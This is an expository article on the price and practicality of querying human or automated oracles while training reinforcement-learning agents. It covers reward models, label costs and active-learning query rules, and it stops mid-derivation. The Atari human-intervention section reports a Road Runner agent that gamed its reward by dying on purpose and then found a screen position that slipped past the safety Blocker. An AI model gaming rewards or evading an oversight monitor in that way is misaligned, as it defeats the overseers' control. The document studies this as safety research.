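# Cost and practicality limits on querying a human or automated oracle during agent training

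## How an agent learns by asking an oracle

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which training gradually changes to increase the total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but many tasks that people want done have no score.

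If a designer gives a robot learning to clear a table one point for every object that leaves the tabletop, the robot can earn the maximum score by sweeping the plates onto the floor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses table cleaning as an example of a task where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

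An agent can instead learn by asking an oracle, which is any source it can consult during training, such as a person, a program, a laboratory test or another model. Each request is a query, and the answer becomes a label once the training software stores it. Every answer requires wages, fees, waiting or computation. Querying is limited because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, during which it meets far more situations than an oracle can practically judge.

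### The training loop

The simplest arrangement would have a person beside the robot score each action as it happens. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this rarely works because it takes too much effort, training has to stop and wait for every score, and people find it hard to score consistently. Most of the methods in their survey therefore put a reward model between the oracle and the agent. This model is trained on the oracle's past answers to predict how the oracle would answer new questions. For the table robot, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

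1. The robot observes the state: two cups, a plate, and the position of its own gripper.
2. The policy selects an action, such as gripping the nearer cup, and the robot carries it out. The reward model scores the action.
3. The robot may send a query. It could send two short videos of recent attempts and ask which is better.
4. The oracle answers, and the answer joins the store of labels.
5. The training software refits the reward model to all the labels so far.
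6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward, and the robot goes back to the table.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps of practice, questioning and refitting at the same time, so the agent kept practising while a person watched clips. Because the reward model scores every step the agent takes, the person had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Some methods skip the reward model and use the answers to change the policy directly.

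The questions have to continue throughout training because a better policy brings the robot into situations its early attempts never reached. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to very long rallies.

### Four kinds of question

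| Kind of query | What the table robot might ask | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an action | How good was it to lift the plate by its rim? | A number, such as 0.5 |
| Comparison | Which of these two clips shows better clearing? | First, second, equal, or cannot compare |
| Correct action | What should the gripper have done here? | "Take the cup by the handle", or a person guides the arm |
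| Safety judgement | Is it safe to slide the knife towards the edge? | Safe or unsafe |

A reward scores an action on an absolute scale, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores. Their method uses comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. On simulated robots, even when a program supplied exact scores, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the scores, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari video games, neither approach was consistently better.

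Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a choice between two clips conveys only one bit of information. If the robot drops the cup in both clips, the person can call them equal but cannot say that both were bad. Kharyal and colleagues instead ask people to rate one clip at a time as bad, neutral or good, which can convey up to about 1.6 bits per answer. Researchers disagree about whether people find rating easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which rating took less mental effort, while Kaufmann and colleagues judge comparisons generally easier to supply because the second clip gives the person something to measure the first against.

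Asking for the correct action demands more of the oracle, who must know how to do the task, not just recognise when it has gone well. The person can supply the action afterwards, as a correction, or take over while the robot is moving, as an intervention. The same difficulty arises with language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

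A system can learn a separate reward model from safety judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that learned its main task from comparisons and trained a second model on yes-or-no judgements of individual actions. In the table robot, the first model would reward clearing the table quickly, and the second would penalise swinging the arm past a guest's face.

### Human and automated oracles

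A human oracle is a person who answers the queries, such as a hired labeller, an engineer, a user or a specialist. An automated oracle answers without a person judging each case. For example, a scale under the table could detect whether anything is still on it. Among recent developments in training language models, Liu and colleagues list feedback from another AI model and "verifiable rewards", where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known result.

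An automated oracle can still be expensive or give poor answers. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinical trial in which the reward is the patient's outcome and only expensive medical tests can measure it. The scale is consistent, but it cannot distinguish plates on a tray from plates on the floor. A trained model that stands in for a person can judge more than a scale can, but it makes its own errors.

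### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison tells the robot which attempt was better, while the policy needs numbers to learn from. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that the reward model gives clip A a total reward of $r_A$ and clip B a total of $r_B$. The probability that the oracle prefers A is then

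$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the robot carries a cup to the tray in clip A, for a reward of 2, and drags it there in clip B, for a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The oracle should therefore prefer clip A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. Training works backward from the oracle's actual answers, adjusting the reward model to make them as probable as possible.

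The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards, as Liu and colleagues note.

The formula also assumes that the oracle often makes mistakes when two clips are nearly equal and almost never does when one is far better. Real people sometimes press the wrong key whatever the clips show, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. Other researchers multiply the reward difference by a reliability factor, usually written β. When β is zero, the oracle answers at random, and as β grows, its answers approach perfect accuracy. An oracle that errs more often on close pairs can be more useful than a perfect one, because its errors reveal how close the pairs are. Kaufmann and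 colleagues point out that a perfect oracle reveals only the order.

### Budget, price and regret

Researchers state the limit on questions in two ways. The first is a query budget, a fixed upper limit on the number or total price of queries. The table robot might be allowed 700 questions, the number Christiano and colleagues asked people for each of their simulated robotics tasks. A budget can also limit time. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten specialists used each of two interfaces for seven three-minute rounds, so an interface that let them answer faster had an advantage. Under a plain budget, the agent has no reason to finish with questions unused, because they are worth nothing at the end.

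The second way is to attach a cost to every answer. Krueger and colleagues study this arrangement under the name active reinforcement learning. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs $c$, in the same units as the reward, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query cost. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count toward the total reward. For example, a plate that the robot moves to the tray counts even if no one reports it to the robot.

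Regret measures how far the agent falls short. It is the reward lost by not having followed the best policy from the start, though some results use a stated reference policy, such as an expert's, in place of the best one. Krueger and colleagues add the query costs. For a simple problem in which the agent picks one of several actions in each of $n$ rounds, they write

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

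Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent queried the oracle in that round and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value.

Suppose the table robot has 100 rounds. Carrying cups singly earns 1.0 on average and stacking them earns 0.6, but the robot does not know this. Without asking, it would stack every time, for a regret of 100 × 0.4 = 40. Suppose it instead tries each method ten times, pays for all twenty answers, and then uses the better method for the remaining rounds. The ten rounds of stacking lose 4. If each answer costs 0.5, the answers add 10, and the total regret of 14 is well below 40. If each answer costs 2, they add 40, and the total regret of 44 is worse than if the robot had never asked.

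The formula leaves out some practical costs. Krueger and colleagues assume that every answer arrives immediately and costs the same, though they acknowledge that keeping a person on call is itself costly. A labeller's wage is also measured in money and the robot's reward is not, so someone has to decide how to convert between them, for example by setting how many dropped cups are equivalent to an hour of labelling.

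### Simulated oracles

Much of the experimental work on querying uses a program, called a simulated oracle, instead of a human to answer the agent's queries. The experimenter chooses a task with a known reward formula and hides the formula from the agent, and the oracle uses the formula to answer queries. For example, the oracle compares two clips of the table robot by adding up the hidden rewards in each and choosing the clip with the higher total.

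*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for learning from comparisons, gives two reasons for not running such tests with real people. Nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check what the agent has learned, and trials with people are too slow for comparing many algorithms. Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on four tasks with ten runs of each, for a total of 80 training runs. At an hour of labelling per run, one person would need two full working weeks.

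Because people make mistakes, Lee and colleagues also gave their simulated oracle flaws, one at a time. One version chooses its answers randomly, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model, and another reverses 10% of its answers. Others decline to judge when both clips are poor, declare a tie when their total rewards are close, or give extra weight to the end of a clip. Both algorithms coped with ties and skipped questions, and on the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, these responses helped more than a perfect oracle's forced choices. Wrong answers often severely hurt learning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same flaws to yes-or-no judgements of single clips.

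In direct comparisons, human answers train agents modestly less well on average than simulated ones, but the gap varies by task. In the robotics tests of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better, apparently because the instructions told them to favour an upright robot. On Atari games, 5,500 human answers often taught the agent about as much as 3,300 simulated ones. Each of these human results comes from a single training run, however. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores over seven datasets of 78.6 with a simulated oracle and 75.5 with people, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

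A simulated oracle replies instantly, whereas the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds to answer an average query and worked at uneven rates. One of them departed from the usual schedule, and the agent's progress on that task became irregular. People's answers also change as they work, which a simulated oracle with a fixed error rate does not capture. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how practice improves answers, fatigue and boredom degrade them, and earlier clips influence how people judge later ones.

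Human inconsistency also differs from simulated noise. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored agents in real time, and the same person gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour. People also disagree with each other. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which pairs of judges agreed only about 73% of the time. Imitating a particular person is harder still. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users, which correct a program that writes software, with records of five researchers at work. Where a researcher had made a correction, the simulation recovered the preference behind it about two thirds of the time.

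People who want something other than what the reward formula measures may be the hardest to simulate. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with the true total reward displayed above each clip. For some pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. People can also miss what the formula measures. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent that learned behaviour that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle. An experiment that uses a program to read the hidden reward cannot reveal this failure, because the program does not rely on a camera view.

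## What a query costs

A simulated oracle answers instantly and almost for free, so an experiment that uses one can count an agent's queries but cannot price them. When a person answers, the buyer pays for the time each answer takes, at a rate that depends on the person's expertise. The buyer also pays for answers that turn out to be unusable:

$$\text{price per usable answer} = \frac{\text{hours per answer} \times \text{hourly pay}}{\text{share of answers kept}}$$

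The share of answers kept can affect the cost of usable examples as much as the wage does. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether the word "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several, at a cost of \$40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers paid all the workers but used only the answers of those they retained, so 100 usable examples cost \$93.33. Local students, whom the researchers recruited with more care, cost \$68.75 per 100, which was cheaper than the crowdworkers once the discarded answers were counted.

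Fatigue also raises the cost of queries indirectly, because the buyer has to throw away answers, ask a second person, or hire someone to look for mistakes.

### Prices for human answers

Simple human judgements cost less than ten cents each in two recent studies. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates made 10,800 judgements of language models' answers. Each worked for about six hours and received a \$75 gift card, or about two cents for each six-second judgement. Their department allowed no larger payment, so this is not quite a market price. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people earned £9 an hour, about \$12, for labelling hate speech in TikTok comments. Labelling 5,000 comments cost \$416, or 8.3 cents each, which pays for about 25 seconds of work at that wage.

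Experts cost more per hour, and the questions that need them usually take longer. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed legal documents written by a language model. The median comparison of two documents took 1.92 minutes, and scoring one document against a list of criteria took 4.73 minutes. Many of the lawyers worked without pay, so Yang and colleagues valued their time at \$1,000 an hour for those at large law firms and \$125 an hour for the rest. A comparison therefore costs about \$32 at the higher rate and \$4 at the lower.

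The comparisons were also better than the scores at identifying which documents the model had been told to make higher quality. However, some of that speed may have come from using length as a shortcut. The better documents were usually longer, and in a follow-up test Yang and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them was associated with length. They do not treat all of this as bias, because length may be part of what makes a legal document good.

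Whole pieces of professional work take even longer to assess. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals grade the resulting spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Each assessment took 109 minutes on average and cost \$86. That figure uses the median wage for each occupation, which probably understates what experts with an average of 14 years' experience would charge. Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI laboratories, says on its website that its experts earn more than \$95 an hour on average. At that rate, the same assessment would cost about \$173. Trained annotators for *TRACER* (2026) earned much less, at 50 RMB an hour, or roughly \$7.

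The table applies these prices to the 700-answer budget of Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks. Their comparisons were so quick that all 700 would cost about \$10 at \$12 an hour.

| Question and oracle | Time per answer | Price per answer | Price of 700 answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of a model's answer, student | 6 seconds | 2 cents | \$15 | *Flaw or Artifact?* |
| Hate-speech label, online worker | About 25 seconds | 8.3 cents | \$58 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
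| Meaning of "they", crowdworker | 36 to 72 seconds | 93 cents if usable | \$653 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Comparison of legal documents, lawyer | 1.9 minutes | \$4 or \$32 | \$2,800 or \$22,400 | Yang and colleagues |
| Review of professional work, expert | 109 minutes | \$86 | \$60,200 | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Several entries are calculated from reported times and wages. They leave out the cost of recruiting people, training them and building the software they use.

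When people supplied the correct actions by demonstrating website tasks for *TimeWarp* (2026), they took 1 minute 57 seconds per goal, with an average of 1.3 retries per task. Their time fell to 27 seconds per goal when they instead corrected a written plan and left an AI agent to carry it out. These tasks were short, and demonstrating them would have taken several times as long if people had also needed to write down their reasoning.

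### Prices for automated answers

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to label 25,974 TikTok comments for \$28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels cost roughly 77 times as much. At the GPT-5.2 rate, a budget of 700 answers would cost 75 cents. The labelling used OpenAI's batch service, which is cheaper but slower, so answers would cost more for an agent that needs each one before its next step.

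The provider's price may not reflect the full cost of running the model. For this reason, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no cost figure for its language models, and notes that running them on a university's computers would have cost more than the researchers spent.

An automated oracle's price can also be hard to predict. Language model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) considers an oracle that can search, run tools and call other models before it replies. The agent sees the tokens in its question and in the final answer, but the tokens the oracle uses in between may appear only on the bill. Two questions of the same length can therefore differ greatly in price if one needs a quick lookup and the other a long search. When this hidden work makes up most of the cost, asking fewer questions saves more than shortening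 them.

Other automated oracles depend on equipment or physical processes, such as the medical tests in Krueger and colleagues' clinical trial, and some rewards take a long simulation to compute.

### Delay and availability

An agent can train around the clock, but a person works about eight hours a day, so continuous cover takes at least three people. They must also be paid while they wait for questions. If a specialist paid \$95 an hour waits for an agent that asks four one-minute questions an hour, each answer costs \$23.75, of which only \$1.58 pays for time spent answering.

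Hiring more reviewers increases the number of answers per day but doesn't make each answer faster. Ten reviewers can assess ten pieces of professional work at once, but each review still takes 109 minutes. Meanwhile, the agent can either pause or keep training. If it keeps training, the answer may concern behaviour that its policy no longer produces.

When a person must approve every action, the environment has to run at human speed. A programmer can slow down a video game or a simulated robot, but not a moving car. Slowing the environment also slows learning, because the agent gets less practice per hour.

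### The Atari human-intervention study

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) quantified the cost of this kind of constant supervision. The researchers wanted an agent to learn a task without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one the human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, so a person had to step in before the mistake happened.

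Atari games have no real catastrophes, so "Trial without Error: Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Human Intervention" defines one for each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these events at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

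Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves. For about 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly while one of them watched every frame and the action the agent proposed. If the action looked catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software stored every frame and action, and whether the overseer had intervened.

The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block any action that looked even slightly suspicious, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker then replaced the overseer, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

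In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight learned to play well without a catastrophe, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. This reduced catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong, this was because continued training overwrote what the agent had learned about the danger, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn it. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently, which took no further human time. The same Blocker also worked on other Pong agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

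#### The cost formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see during training. The count of catastrophes includes attempts that the overseer blocks.

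In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The person labelled almost 20,000 observations to collect those 120 examples, which is a little over two minutes of watching per example.

The price was this low only because the agent behaved so badly. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, and the ratio rose to around 100,000 observations per catastrophe. If the overseer had started with an agent that was already this careful, each example would have taken about 22 hours to collect:

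$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

Those are 24-hour days. At eight hours a day, the job would take 333 working days, and at \$12 an hour it would cost about \$32,000.

A better-behaved agent takes more human time to oversee, because the overseer must check every observation but the Blocker learns what to block only from the rare dangerous ones. An agent that learns faster can even increase the total time, because it stops supplying dangerous examples sooner. Faster labelling helps only up to a point. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about a tenth of a second per observation, and at that speed the careful agent would still need two weeks of continuous watching.

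Harder games would probably have required more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can die by walking off a ledge, the algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Watching all those frames would have taken a person at least a year.

These longer figures are extrapolations that assume a person labels every observation, including long stretches in which nothing dangerous could happen. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the overseer rest during those stretches, or using agents that look for catastrophes early in training. Resting works only if the software never fails to call the overseer back.

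#### The Road Runner failure

An early version of the Blocker for Road Runner seemed to work for most of the training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to earn more points by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but the agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to stop this because the position looked different from the others.

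The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, less than a tenth of the time it had taken to collect those labels. After retraining, the death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The cost formula does not account for this effect, because it counts labels without allowing for wrong ones.

#### Later versions of the Blocker

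Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, reduced the number of labels by having the person watch an agent that learned to predict the results of its actions and used the predictions to plan. In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of this agent's behaviour matched the human decision 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent. Prakash and colleagues think the planning agent visited a better mix of situations. The planning agent still entered the water 22 times during training, while the ordinary agent, with its own Blocker, entered it 157 times.

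Saunders and colleagues left out catastrophes that the agent cannot avoid at the last moment. A car that is going too fast, for example, may be certain to crash several seconds before it does. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) dealt with such cases in *Look Before You Leap*. Their software simulates several steps ahead before every action and applies the Blocker to the predicted states. This replaces some of the human's foresight with computation, but it depends on accurate predictions. Neither method guarantees that an agent will avoid every catastrophe.

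### The cost of checking long outputs

The Atari overseer could judge a frame in under a second. Many newer agents work for minutes or hours on a single task, such as searching the web or writing software, and the oracle has to judge the whole run. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators needed about 20 minutes to check a run from a customer-service test and 30 minutes for one from a data-analysis test, even though the software had already marked possible errors. Each check took at least 300 times as long as one of Christiano and colleagues' four-second comparisons.

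Without such help, just reading the record can take hours. The failed search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. At about three quarters of an English word per token, that is close to 49,000 words, or more than three hours of ordinary reading. The researchers considered this too slow, so they had a language model suggest where the errors might be, and annotators confirmed, moved or rejected each suggestion. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), which covers long tasks on desktop computers, three stages of human review took 3.15 hours per task, on top of the four hours spent designing and recording it.

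Getting reliable labels multiplies these times, because several people judge each run. In *OSReward* (2026), another test of computer-using agents, three people independently labelled every run, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. The project took roughly 800 hours of human work.

Checking an agent's work can also take so long that the agent's own speed hardly matters. In the tasks of Patwardhan and colleagues, human experts took 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took roughly four and a half, about 90 times faster. At 109 minutes per review, about 24 people would have to work at the same time to keep up with a single copy of the model. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if someone reviews every output, GPT-5 can speed up the work by at most 3.6 times, even if it never makes a mistake.

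A more reliable agent needs less checking, but the saving can be small. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer keeps looking until the expected cost of a missed error no longer justifies another minute. The best checking time is then

$$V = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the share of outputs with an error, $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, and $q^{\dagger}$ is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours of later work. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of outputs contain an error. An agent that errs 40% of the time calls for about 19 minutes of checking per output, and halving its error rate saves only three and a half of them.

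Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked more when he told it errors were more common, but it switched abruptly between checking almost nothing and checking everything. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer skipped most of the figures it would otherwise have checked, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the documents.

A long review takes less expert time per run if one answer can correct many future runs. In *Memento No More* (2025), an expert spent about five minutes reading a failed run, then wrote a hint that addressed that type of mistake. A language model found other places where the hint applied, and the researchers trained the agent to act on it without a reminder. Each finished hint took about 19 minutes of expert time, including checks and revisions, so the 24 hints for a set of office tasks took 7.6 hours.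 This estimate assumes that the expert already knew the tasks and never had to wait for the software.

### Price and understanding

People overseeing an AI agent may be able to understand any particular action but lack the budget to examine all of them. This problem may be more common than the one discussions of AI oversight often focus on, in which people could not understand the actions at all. A programmer reviewing a change to a large piece of software may need to read the surrounding code, the tests and the original request. Given a day, the programmer could probably tell whether the change was good. An agent in training may produce thousands of such changes, so the budget determines how closely anyone looks at each one.

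Suppose a developer has \$2 million to spend on judging long outputs. If 1,000 answers are enough, each can cost \$2,000, which buys ten hours from an experienced engineer at \$200 an hour. That is more than the total time per task for *AgentHorizon*, including design and recording. If training needs 100,000 answers, each can cost only \$20, which buys six minutes of the engineer's time. The annotators for *Counsel* needed at least three times as long, even with possible errors marked.

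The illustration depends on the number 1,000, which is a guess. It could be realistic if the model has already learned most of what people want from cheap judgements of short outputs and needs only a few careful answers to apply this to long ones. If what it learned does not carry over to long outputs, the six-minute figure applies again.

*SearchAuditor* supports the view that time is often the limit on querying people. Its annotators could assess a suspected error once they knew where to look, but reading everything took too long. For the same reason, researchers try to break long outputs into pieces that a person can check separately.

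Spending more time on a query does not always produce a clear answer. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students identified the step that caused each failure in a set of agent runs. When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, which adds to the cost without proving that the final answer is right. Finding a single cause is harder than deciding whether a run succeeded, but experts also disagree on simpler judgements. Patwardhan and colleagues report that professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time about which piece of work was better.

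The argument from price also fails when an action is so subtle that checking it would use up the whole budget. In practice, a developer who cannot pay for the answer is no better off than one whose reviewers could never work it out. A ten-hour review may also be affordable but arrive too late for an agent that has to act now.

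## When one more answer is worth its price

A medical trial compares two cheap treatments, but doctors charge £5,000 to judge the outcome for each patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, use this example to ask when a trial should stop. Another judgement is worth £5,000 only if it could change which treatment later patients get, and if enough patients remain to benefit.

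At every step, an agent in active reinforcement learning must decide whether to query its reward, which it otherwise doesn't see. Each query deducts $c$ from its total reward, so the agent should query when the value of information, the expected gain in future reward from knowing the answer, exceeds $c$. Krueger and colleagues point out that calculating this value exactly is impractical even for simple problems. Researchers therefore use approximate rules and try to prove how much reward such rules must lose.

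### Ask for a while, then stop

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, where in each round the agent picks one of several options without knowing their average rewards. For example, the table robot chooses between carrying cups one at a time and stacking them.

If every round is alike, the best plan is to query in every round up to some point and then never again. The robot learns nothing about the rewards in a round without a query, so it starts the next round with the same beliefs and one fewer round in which to use an answer. An answer that was not worth asking for in round 50 is therefore not worth asking for in round 51 either. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a fixed budget in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*. They show how to turn any plan that spreads $B$ queries over the rounds into one that makes them all in the first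 $B$ rounds, with the same expected regret.

This plan can fail when rounds differ. If the robot first encounters glass tables in round 500, the answers it got about wooden tables may not help. The options can also change in value, as in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), which measures regret against whichever option is best at each moment. An agent that has used up its query budget before a change cannot detect it.

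The query cost determines how long the agent should keep asking. If answers are free, the agent faces an ordinary bandit problem and can observe every reward. If they are very expensive, it should never ask and just choose the option that seemed best beforehand. At prices in between, it has to balance earning reward while it learns against making a good final choice, because finding the best option requires trying some that turn out worse.

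### Why the usual exploration rules fail

Several standard rules specify when a learning agent should try something new, but none gives it a reason to make a costly query to an oracle.

One such rule is optimism, which gives each uncertain option the highest value the evidence allows and plans as if those values were correct. The robot might assume that stacking cups earns 1.2 and start stacking. If the value really were 1.2, seeing the reward would teach the robot nothing and still incur the query cost $c$, so the plan never includes a query. Thompson sampling rules out queries for the same reason, since it draws one possible set of values at random from the agent's beliefs and plans as if that set were true.

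Schulze and Evans found a similar problem with agents that learn the value of each action from experience and sometimes act at random. Taking an action and querying its reward always earns $c$ less than taking the same action without querying, so these agents learn not to query. They may still try inferior actions, but they don't find out how well those actions worked.

Another approach is to estimate the value of one more answer and ask whenever that value exceeds $c$. This usually makes the agent stop asking too early, because one answer rarely changes a decision. Suppose that carrying cups singly has succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and stacking them in 5 of 10. Another success would raise stacking to 6 of 11, or 55%, and another failure would lower carrying singly to 7 of 11, or 64%. The robot would carry the cups singly in both cases, so the estimated value of the next answer is zero, even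 with a million rounds left. The robot therefore stops asking, although ten more answers could reverse the ranking.

One-step calculations work better when a single answer can resolve the uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses one to decide whether an assistant should ask its user a question. The calculation compares the expected reward of acting now with the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus the cost of asking. If the user wants one of two mugs, the answer to "Which one?" could change what the assistant does next. The calculation also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong action, which makes acting without asking less risky.

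In principle, the agent could consider every sequence of answers it might get. If each reward is either success or failure, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states on the order of $T^{2k}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $k$ the number of options. With two options, 100 rounds give about 100 million states and 10,000 rounds give about $10^{16}$.

### The mind-changing cost rule

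Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this calculation. The agent estimates how many answers in a row it would need before the second-best option could overtake the best. It then compares the price of all those answers with the reward it expects to lose by committing to the current favourite for good. It asks if

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the estimated number of answers, $\widehat{\text{Regret}}$ is the expected loss from committing now, and $\alpha$ is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to ask.

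For two options, their estimate of $\hat{m}$ is

$$\hat{m} = 2\left[(N+1)\hat{\Delta}\right]^2$$

rounded up to a whole number of at least 1. Here $N$ is the number of answers about the second-best option and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimated gap between the two. For the robot, with ten answers and a gap of 0.2, this gives $2 \times (11 \times 0.2)^2 = 9.68$, or about ten answers. At a price of 0.5 they would cost 5.

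If the robot expects to lose 0.02 per round by committing now, it would lose 20 over 1,000 remaining rounds, so with $\alpha = 1$ it should ask. With only 200 rounds left, it would lose 4, so it should stop asking. Another approach multiplies the value of one more answer by the number of rounds left, which would still give zero.

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. It didn't quite beat the best competing method at either cost, but it performed more consistently across the two. Some competing methods ignored the query cost and did badly when it was high. In a test with six options, the rule did slightly better on average than a stopping time fixed in advance, and was less sensitive to how the researchers set it.

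### How many answers to buy

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, derive a formula for the number of answers to buy. They start with a standard bandit algorithm that observes every reward. Over $n$ rounds, its regret is typically at most $K\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the problem, so its average regret per round is at most $K/\sqrt{n}$.

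The agent pays for answers in the first $n$ rounds and then continues without any. The derivation assumes that its average regret per round does not get worse after the answers stop. Over all $T$ rounds, the regret from imperfect choices is then at most $TK/\sqrt{n}$. Adding the price of the answers gives

$$\text{total regret} \leq cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Buying more answers increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where one more answer costs exactly as much as it saves:

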